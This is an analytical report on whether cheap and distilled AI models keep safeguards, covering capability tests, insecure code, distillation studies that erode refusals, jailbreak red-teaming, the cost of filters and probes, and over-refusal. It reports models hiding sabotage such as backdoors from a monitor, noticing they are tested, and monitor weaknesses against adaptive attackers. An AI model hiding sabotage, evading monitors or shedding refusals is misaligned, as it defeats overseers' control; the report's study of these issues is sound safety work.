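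A year later, the small model had become capable enough to need filters. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it sells the model with the filters it used for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also restrict some biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5 also lacks these broader filters, although its overall capability score is almost as high as that of Opus 5.5 (167.93 against 169.12). Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 in its ability to help develop new weapons.

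Haiku 5.5 is better evidence than Haiku 4.5 of whether price affects safeguards. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 without ASL-3 safeguards, which could have been because it was following its safety policy or because it was saving money on a cheap product. When Haiku 5.5, the next Haiku model, crossed the threshold, Anthropic added the filters, which suggests that the decision depended on the model's ability rather than its price.

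This approach depends on accurate capability tests, and Anthropic tests its budget models less thoroughly. It used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's weapons-related abilities, without the tests with human experts and participants that it runs on some models. Anthropic also checked Haiku 4.5 for misbehavior less thoroughly than earlier models because Haiku 4.5 was not at the frontier. In 9% of the conversations in that check, the model openly speculated that it might be in a test, which reduced Anthropic's trust in the results. If a company underestimates a budget model's abilities, it may sell a dangerous model without the filters that its own policy calls for.

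### Unwilling or unable

Testers can also mistake a model that is too weak to help for one that refuses. The difference matters because a more capable successor will need safeguards that the weak model never had.

The best way to check whether a model is safe or just weak is to give it legitimate tasks about as difficult as the harmful ones. Bonás and colleagues did this and found that some models with few harmful actions also failed at ordinary office work. Another way is to examine the answers that get past a model's safeguards, as Tseng and colleagues did for Google's Gemma-2B, the smallest model in their test and one of the hardest to jailbreak. Depending on the attack, between 62.9% and 92.4% of its answers received the lowest harm score, which they counted as refusals, though a useless answer could also get that score. But when the safeguards failed, Gemma-2B gave structured answers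 about as specific as those of much larger models, so weakness was probably not the main reason for its good results.

Sometimes both explanations are true. Anthropic tested how well its models could hide sabotage, such as installing a backdoor, from a monitoring program. When the program couldn't see the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49% of the time. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, which is a good sign, but the program also caught most of its attempts, and being caught is not a safeguard in the model.

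A model can also look safe by refusing too much. Meta's Llama-2 models gave the fewest harmful answers in tests by Jindal and colleagues, but they often refused requests, which would have made them less useful to ordinary customers.

### Insecure code

Budget models do somewhat worse on a different kind of safety, which is whether the code they write for honest users is secure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 small programming tasks and collected 100 programs per task from each. Every task involved a security risk, but the instructions did not mention security. They ran each program to check whether it worked, then tried an attack on it. Their main measure was

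gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models, each a flagship and a compact model from the same company and generation. They compared each pair twice, once on a single attempt at each task and once on the best result in 50 attempts. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 22 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. If tier made no difference, about one of the 22 would be significant by chance, so compact models probably do have wider gaps than flagships in at least some families.

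The exception was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap on a single attempt was 4.8 percentage points narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In OpenAI's newest pair, by contrast, the compact GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap 6.3 points wider than that of the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's gap, at about 19%, was still much narrower than the 28% of Google's flagship, so a buyer would have gained more from choosing the right company than from paying for the top tier.

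DeepSeek's V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but less of it was secure, so it had a wider gap between working and secure code. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as the full GLM 4.7, but only because it wrote less working code and less secure code by similar amounts. Newer compact models aren't always more secure than older ones. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of weakness that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely.

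## Do distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards?

A distilled model learns its teacher's refusals only if its training data contains enough of them, and the training can erase refusals the model already had. Filters and abuse monitoring are never transferred, because they stay on the teacher's servers. But researchers have restored most of the missing refusals with as few as 1,000 examples, so a cheap model doesn't have to be unsafe just because its developer distilled it.

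### Where refusals drop out

To distil a model, a developer sends prompts to the teacher, decides which answers to keep, and trains the student to reproduce them. Refusals can be lost at every step. DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented example. DeepSeek released it with six smaller students, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

The choice of prompts limits what a student model can learn from its teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about three-quarters of the roughly 805,000 training examples were math or code problems, which don't call for refusals. About 178,000 others covered general tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. It is unclear how many of these were refusals.

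DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. That makes sense for math, but a developer that applied a similar rule to sensitive questions would throw out every refusal as a failure to answer.

It also matters which version of the teacher wrote the answers. DeepSeek took the reasoning answers from an unfinished R1, before the last round of training, in which it scored answers for safety. The students therefore learned mostly from a version of R1 without that safety training. (The finished R1 was easy to jailbreak too, so it didn't have much to pass on either.)

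The simplest kind of training uses only the text of the teacher's answers. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ)

where *q*₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, *q*₂ to the second, and so on. The formula treats a refusal like any other text. A refusal is also short. DeepSeek's math examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so if every token counts equally, a 60-token refusal has about 1% of the weight of one math answer.

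A filter on the teacher's service can still affect the student indirectly. If it blocks requests about hacking, whoever is collecting the answers gets few examples of hacking. This leaves the student without the skill but doesn't teach it to refuse, so someone could train the skill into it later without having to remove a refusal.

The result also depends on the student's earlier training. Distillation can weaken refusals the student had already learned, and a student with no refusal training has only what the new data provides. A developer can also deliberately teach a student the teacher's refusals, though this can backfire.

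### DeepSeek's R1 students

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, which already had refusal training, and the model DeepSeek distilled from R1 using Llama as the base. They also tested R1 itself, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each model behaved safely.

| Test (number of cases) | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B student | R1 |
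|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 52.9% safe | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool for running code (500) | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama, the model it started from, on all four tests. The cyberattack gap is only about 18 requests and could be due to chance, but the 27-point gap in misuse of the code tool is far too large for that. The student was also less safe than its teacher, R1, on two of the tests, so its safety didn't simply fall between theirs. It wasn't just more willing to answer everything, since it fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama.

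Distillation also made the unsafe answers more useful. In the phishing test, Zhou and colleagues used software to score, from 0 to 5, how skillfully each model manipulated its target. Llama averaged 1.61, the distilled model 1.96 and R1 2.89.

The other five students show a larger gap, but probably not for the same reason. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared these students with ordinary chat models of the same size and family on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public tests, one of which used jailbreaks. They then trained the students on 1,000 safety examples and retested them.

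| Size and family | Ordinary chat model | R1 student | R1 student after safety training | Change in reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Qwen | 81.6% safe | 35.8% | 90.3% | −1.2 points |
| 7B, Qwen | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | −3.0 |
| 8B, Llama | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | −1.1 |
| 14B, Qwen | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% | −1.4 |
| 32B, Qwen | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% | +1.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe the chat models as safety-trained versions of the models that DeepSeek started from, which implies that the students started from versions without that training. If so, the first two columns of results don't show the same models before and after distillation. The students would have had few refusals to lose, and DeepSeek's data didn't teach them to refuse often enough.

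The students did better in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecom company China Unicom, compared all six with chat models from the same families. On average, the students refused slightly fewer risky questions (59.4% against 60.7%) but also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). The researchers suggest that the smaller math models and Llama originally had little Chinese training material on these subjects and gained some from DeepSeek's data. The 14B and 32B students were exceptions, with about 1% harmful answers against none for their chat counterparts. All six students also refused fewer questions involving discrimination. So DeepSeek's data did teach some safe behavior, but not evenly across subjects or languages.

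Even when an R1 student refuses, the refusal may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of the 8B student's written reasoning determined whether it refused. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. One suggested explanation is that the student learned the form of careful reasoning without its full function. This is plausible, but distillation alone can't explain the difference, because OpenAI also used large-scale distillation to train gpt-oss.

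Some published results for "DeepSeek-R1" are for a distilled student model. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025) reported unsafe answers to 12% of 1,260 test prompts from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1.2% from OpenAI's o3-mini, but the DeepSeek model it tested was the 70B student built on Llama.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

A student can become less safe even when its training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, using a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. All three students already had refusal training.

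They used a richer form of distillation than the one described above. Half the loss came from the reference answers in the dataset, and half from the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each next token. The student therefore also learned to which alternative tokens the teacher assigned high probability.

The researchers varied only the prompt template, the format of the training text. Some students trained on text in a chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and others trained on the same text without markers. The researchers then tested every student as a customer would use it, with the chat template. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered in two public tests.

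| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled without chat markers | Distilled with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

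The chat template led to more harmful answers in every row. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the template's markers are closely tied to the refusals a model learned earlier, so training on thousands of harmless examples in the same format may overwrite that connection.

To check whether the change went deeper than the students' wording, they looked at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. They estimated a "refusal direction" from the difference between two averages:

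*r* = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) / length of that difference

They then compared this direction before and after distillation using cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction stayed the same and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. Without chat markers, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99. With them, it fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. But cosine similarity doesn't capture everything that matters. Llama's direction hardly moved without the markers (0.97), yet the model answered more than twice as many HarmBench requests after distillation.

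Distillation is probably only part of the cause. The researchers also trained the students on the same data without a teacher. With chat markers, Gemma then answered 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation, and Qwen's results were also about the same either way. On HarmBench, two of the three students did clearly worse with a teacher, namely Llama (39.8% with a teacher, 22.5% without) and Gemma (19.6% with, 13.3% without). Learning from a teacher therefore seems to add to the damage in some cases, but further training on harmless data can weaken safeguards even without a teacher, which is a risk for every company that adapts an open-weight model.

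The results don't clearly support the researchers' further conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. Gemma answered 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests when only its side used chat markers and 16.9% when only the teacher's side did. The rate reached 51.4% only when both sides used them. Llama's HarmBench rate stayed close to its starting point whenever the two formats differed. Perhaps the students learned less from a teacher whose format didn't match their own.

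Leaving out the chat markers requires no extra computing, but it loses much of the benefit of distillation. Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the markers and only to 23.6 without them. A mixture of both formats kept most of the gain, at 29.6, but Gemma still answered 38.9% of SORRY-Bench requests. A developer that chose a format by its instruction-following score alone would pick the less safe model without noticing.

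### When copied refusals backfire

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made their student models less safe by training them on the teacher's refusals, the obvious remedy for lost safeguards.

The study trained three open-weight chat models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 unsafe prompts in ten languages. It had to use the text alone because OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities. The test used 3,150 other prompts, including some in Swahili and Javanese, which were not among the training languages. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

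| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Three larger student models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. The main runs adjusted about 0.5% of each model's parameters, but adjusting all of Gemma's gave nearly the same result (19.8%).

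Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce each other. The best supported is that many of o1-mini's responses were not plain refusals. A language model classed about a third of the responses as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or cautious handling of a role-play. These responses were safe, but a student model could learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where o1-mini stops. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. However, this also cut the training data by over 40%. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from less training.

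They also suggest that distillation amplified small weaknesses in o1-mini. This seems less plausible as a main cause, since all three student models learned from the same responses and only Gemma got much worse.

Their third explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier skills. The students lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on a test of school math. Safety improved after training on simple refusals, but the math scores stayed low. Forgetting may therefore explain the loss in math, but not why the choice of refusals made such a difference to safety.

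### Restoring refusals

The safety training in *STAR-1* also copied a teacher's responses, and it worked on all five students. The teacher was R1, which was much easier to jailbreak than o1, the larger version of o1-mini. The training therefore didn't depend on a safe teacher, and it probably worked because of how the answers were selected.

Wang and colleagues collected about 41,000 harmful requests and gave R1 a written safety policy to apply to each one. GPT-4o then scored R1's reasoning and answers for safety, use of the right policy and sound logic. Only 2,368 responses, about 6%, got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to a set of 1,000, balanced by subject and source. Training the 8B student on this set took 45 minutes with eight graphics cards.

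The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. For the two smallest students, 1,000 responses with middling scores produced models that were about 12 points less safe on average than the 1,000 best. A rival dataset, SafeChain, has 40,000 examples and left both students at about 71% safe answers, compared with over 90% for STAR-1. *R1-ACT* (2025) found much the same with another set of 1,000 examples. After training on these, the 8B student gave harmful answers to 6.9% of test prompts, against 59.0% with all of SafeChain and 62.7% with a 1,000-example sample of it. (The two papers give very different safety figures for SafeChain, so results from one shouldn't be set against results from the other.)

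The examples also need to include the reasoning when the student is a reasoning model. When Wang and colleagues removed R1's written reasoning from the data, the 7B student's share of safe answers fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. Ordinary chat models did slightly better without the reasoning. A developer that sees only a teacher's final answers may therefore find it harder to teach refusals to a reasoning model.

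How much ability a student loses depends on how its safeguards are repaired. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which reviews several methods, notes that training on short stock refusals can get a student refusing again but substantially weaken its reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) measured the 8B student's reasoning before and after different repairs. The score fell from 67.7 to 64.5 with STAR-1 and to 62.9 with another method that uses the same data. ThinkSafe's own method left it at 67.6. This method tells the student to refuse, filters the resulting refusals, and trains the student on them. Its success suggests the student could already write decent refusals but seldom did so unprompted. However, the student gave harmful answers more often with this method (19.1%) than with STAR-1 (13.6%).

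Zhang, Lei and colleagues used about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning problems. The six students then refused 66.9% of risky questions in Chinese, up from 59.4%, and their harmful answers fell by half to 1.6%. Their coding scores dropped by up to about four points. According to the paper's text, the method raised refusals by 18.39 points across R1 and its students, but the paper's table shows a gain of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%.

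The more serious side effect is refusing harmless requests. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), STAR-1 raised the 7B student's refusals of harmless questions from 1.6% to 36.4%, a rate few customers would tolerate. Wang and colleagues also noticed the problem and added up to 915 harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones. Across two students, the share of harmless questions answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

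Refusals restored by safety training also work best when the harm is obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model pieced together fragments of a longer text. The 7B student gave unsafe answers about 66% of the time before training on STAR-1 and 45% of the time afterward.

Given these results, the cost of safety training is a poor excuse for releasing a distilled model that refuses almost nothing. Anyone can reuse an existing dataset, and the computing is cheap. Developers are probably deterred more by losing a few points on reasoning tests, which matters if they advertise their scores, and by the work of stopping the model from refusing customers' harmless requests.

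### Accusations of unauthorized distillation

DeepSeek openly described how it distilled R1 into other models. In 2026, much of the political argument has been about whether Chinese companies secretly distilled American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article includes neither Kratsios's evidence nor a reply from Moonshot.

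It does offer its own argument, based on K3's uneven results. K3 scored well on general benchmarks but only 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so someone who collected Claude's answers through the public service would get few examples of hacking. A student model trained on those answers could match Claude at ordinary programming and still be much worse at building attacks.

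That is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. GLM-5.2 did even worse on the same benchmark (24.4%), and Chinese models have trailed American ones in CAISI's cyber comparisons since early 2025. K3's result would be unsurprising even if Moonshot had never used Claude. A model can also absorb a rival's answers from web pages without anyone intending it, as DeepSeek's V3-Base may have done.

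If Moonshot distilled Fable, K3 did not inherit the protection that Fable's customers encounter. K3 attempted offensive hacking in government tests, but so did the leading American models with their filters off. Fable may therefore have had few trained refusals of hacking for K3 to copy, and K3 could not have copied the filters.

Measuring what K3 lost or gained through distillation would require a second version of the model, trained without the disputed data, and only Moonshot could make one. Outsiders could compare K3's refusals with Fable's across many subjects, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to test Fable with its filters off. The comparison would show how much the two models' refusals differ, but not whether distillation was the reason.

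## What do safeguards cost to run?

Anthropic says running its latest filter takes about 1% of the computing needed for one of its expensive models. For a very cheap model, a filter sold at a fixed price per token can cost more than the model itself. Safeguard work before release is the greatest burden for developers with few sales.

For a provider that sells *Q* million tokens a year, safety overhead per million tokens is roughly

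overhead = *F* / *Q* + *f* + *g* × *r* + *L*

where *F* is the year's fixed spending, *f* is the cost of filtering and logging a million tokens, *g* is the number of flagged exchanges in them that a person reviews, *r* is the cost of one review, and *L* is the profit lost by refusing harmless requests.

The fixed costs cover safety data, red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system before criminals do), and the staff who write policies and investigate abuse, though a provider with more abusers will need more investigators. Refusal training is almost entirely a fixed cost.

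*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one round of red-teaming on a prototype filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the filter and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a whole set of dangerous questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, which would cost $472,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour.

### Anthropic's first filters

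The usual figure for the cost of a strong filter, 23.7%, comes from the same paper. It applies to a later version than the prototype. In that version, one filter checks the user's message and another checks the answer. Anthropic made both filters from its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 23.7% is an estimate from list prices, and nobody measured the computing directly. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Ignoring a single token that the input filter writes, the overhead is

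*h* × (19,323 + 607) / (*p* × 19,323 + *q* × 607)

where *h* is Haiku's input price and *p* and *q* are Sonnet's input and output prices. With *h* at $0.80 per million tokens, *p* at $3 and *q* at $15, this gives 23.8%, which is close enough. If Anthropic's profit margin was higher on one model than on the other, the true share was different.

The figure also depends on how much of the traffic is input. Claude.ai's exchanges were almost all input, which a filter has to read in full but the main model processes cheaply. For a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer, the same formula gives about 9%.

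These filters raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14% to 95% in automated tests. They also added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. But they covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with the broader rules from the red-teaming exercise, the rate of wrongful refusals was about 1.74%. The prototype that had withstood the human attackers refused far more often and used filters made from the larger Sonnet. So no single version had combined few refusals and low running costs with resistance to thousands of hours of human attack.

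### How the cost fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four safeguard designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count a jailbreak as serious if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Requests refused |
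|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output (earlier design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, filter if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from not running the expensive filter on everything. In the third design, the small filter costs about a third as much as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the large filter on every exchange, the cost is

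1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The fourth design replaces the small filter with a probe, which reuses the activations that the main model computes anyway. In its simplest form, the probe's score is

σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe is practically free, and it passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the relative cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. That accounts for the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report between the last two designs.

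The probe and the filter also catch some attacks that the other misses. Anthropic averages their scores for exchanges that reach the second stage, so the probe improves the safeguard and lowers its cost.

The 1% figure is from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which says the system would add about that much computing to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The trial ran on traffic for the smaller Sonnet 4.5, where the same second-stage filter would probably be a larger share of the computing.

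Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the improvement looks smaller in the table. The earlier design in this comparison refused 0.073% of production requests, so the fall was about a third, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on wrongful refusals by the filter.

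The cheapest design may not be the most secure. The attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, but if the earlier design's rate still applied, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, there is no sign that the saving weakened the filter.

### Other developers' figures

Google reached a similar design for screening requests for help with hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking all traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a filter. Sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes in Gemini.

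Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and training on long prompts costs over ten times as much. The researchers also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

OpenAI has published a much higher figure. In some 2025 launches, it used up to 16% of total computing for safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before judging content. This adds up to 19% to the rest of the computing (16/84). The figure is a maximum, and OpenAI says it starts launches with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it also runs small classifiers first, so the reasoning model has to check only part of the traffic.

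Staged filtering isn't limited to expensive developers, since DeepSeek's filter for R1 also starts with a cheap keyword check.

### The same filter on cheap and expensive models

A host can pay to use an existing filter instead of building one. Maxim AI's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists Meta's 12-billion-parameter filter at $0.20 per million tokens from the host Together AI, and CloudPrice's *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives the same price at another host, Groq. TokenCalc's *Meta Llama/Llama Guard 3 8B* lists an older, smaller version at $0.055 per million tokens.

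The table shows those two prices as a share of different models' output prices. The Claude and first DeepSeek prices are from April 2026, and the Gemma prices are the Sydney rates in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Filter at $0.20 | Filter at $0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $25 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.48 | 5.7% | 1.6% |
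| DeepSeek V4 Pro after its 75% price cut | $0.87 | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | $0.30 | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.0824 | 243% | 67% |

A provider could easily absorb a safeguard cost of 0.8% of the revenue from each answer, but a cost of 67% would take most of it. The two DeepSeek rows also show how a price cut makes the same safeguard less affordable.

Long inputs make the problem worse, because a filter usually charges the same for reading input and output while models charge less for input. With Claude.ai's average exchange, the $0.20 filter would cost about 11% of V4 Pro's April price, and about twice the price of Gemma 3 12B. (These are retail prices, before any discount for repeated input. A host that runs the filter on its own machines may pay much less.)

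The calculation holds for a filter of fixed size that reads everything. It doesn't hold if the filter shrinks along with the model, as in the last column of the table, but smaller filters may miss more jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues compared filters of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. A weak model may not need as good a filter, but V4 Pro would need one about as good as an equally capable expensive model would.

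The calculation also fails for probes, because they cost less to run on smaller models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use probes because it has access to the activations, but it would have to train a new one for every model it sells. A company that only resells another host's service can't use them. Probes may also work less well on the smallest models, if those models represent the user's request less accurately.

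Filters that generate reasoning cost more per token screened than their listed input price. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists OpenAI's free-to-download classifier at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If the classifier reads a 1,000-token policy and a 1,000-token exchange, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the check costs $0.00024. That is $0.24 per million tokens of exchanges screened, which is more than Llama Guard 4 costs.

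### Logging and human review

Storing records costs little. At about four characters per token, a trillion tokens of English text fill about four terabytes, which is a few hundred dollars' worth of hard disks.

Human reviewers are much more expensive than automated filters, and their wages don't fall when the price of a model does. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of exchanges and a reviewer on $30 an hour spends two minutes on each. Review then costs $1 per flag, or $0.0005 per exchange. An average Claude.ai exchange in the 2025 sample would have cost about $0.067 at Sonnet's list price, so review would add less than 1% to the cost. The same exchange with Gemma 3 12B would cost about $0.002, so review would add about 25%.

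A provider could have staff review only one in ten flagged requests at a tenth of the cost, but it would miss more of the people who sent them. Human review may therefore be harder for a low-cost provider to afford than filtering, which better engineering has already made much cheaper.

### Spreading a fixed budget

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on safety data, red-teaming and staff. The figure is invented to make the arithmetic easy.

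| Tokens sold per year | Cost per million tokens | Share of a $25 price | Share of a $3.48 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $10.00 | 40% | 287% |
| 10 trillion | $1.00 | 4% | 29% |
| 100 trillion | $0.10 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.01 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Sales volume can matter more than price. The same safeguard budget can take up a smaller share of revenue for a cheap developer that sells 100 trillion tokens than for an expensive one that sells 10 trillion. A price cut lowers that share if sales grow enough, but after a 75% cut a developer must sell four times as many tokens just to keep the share the same.

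The hypothetical $10 million budget would be nearly 10% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but only about 0.1% for a company with 100 times the revenue. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks well, so either useful refusal training costs much less than $10 million or Z.ai was willing to spend investors' money on it.

Companies can also share fixed costs. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit founded by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. ROOST aims to build free moderation tools, policy templates and test data so that smaller platforms don't have to start from nothing. A third-party host that uses such tools avoids much of the development cost, but it still has to pay for computing and for someone to handle what the filter flags.

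### Sales lost to wrongful refusals

A provider that wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests loses one sale in 2,000, which is trivial if the customers stay. The larger risk is that they leave. If refusals occur at random, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year has about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at that rate, and about a 98% chance at a rate of 0.38%.

Wrongful refusals affect some customers more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised wrongful refusals more for questions about chemistry, so a chemist might stop using a product whose other customers never notice the filter. Computer security has the same problem, and Hugging Face's switch from Claude to open-weight models during its investigation is the kind of lost business a provider would worry about.

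In their tests, Google's researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic more weight than any other error, including missed attacks, when setting the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm. A low-cost provider may have even more reason to do so if its customers can easily switch to another host that offers the same model.

### Does safety make a model less helpful?

Contrary to a common assumption, a safer model may not have to refuse more harmless requests, so safeguards may not cost providers sales in that way. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models, many of them fairly old and small, refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.032 (p = 0.89), so they concluded that the two failures are practically unrelated.

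That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, one of the study's four test sets, and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. No other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts. The OR-Bench results reproduce the published correlation when Llama 3.3 70B, which served as the grader, is left out. Leaving out Airavata as well changes the correlation to about −0.40, with a p-value near 0.08. Among the remaining 20 models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers, though the evidence is weak.

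The measure of harm is also shaky. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every answer. The graders agreed almost perfectly on wrongful refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on unsafe answers (0.356). Random disagreement like this tends to make a real relationship harder to detect.

Individual models provide better evidence against the assumption. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. The 32B version refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B was about as safe as the small Qwen model but refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts. These are free models, and the prompts contained no jailbreaks, so the results show only that a developer can avoid most wrongful refusals while still refusing obviously harmful requests.

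A trade-off can exist within each model even if it doesn't appear in comparisons between models. Any filter with an adjustable threshold will catch more attacks but also block more innocent users at a stricter setting. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in refusal training when they added harmless questions to their safety data for models distilled from R1.

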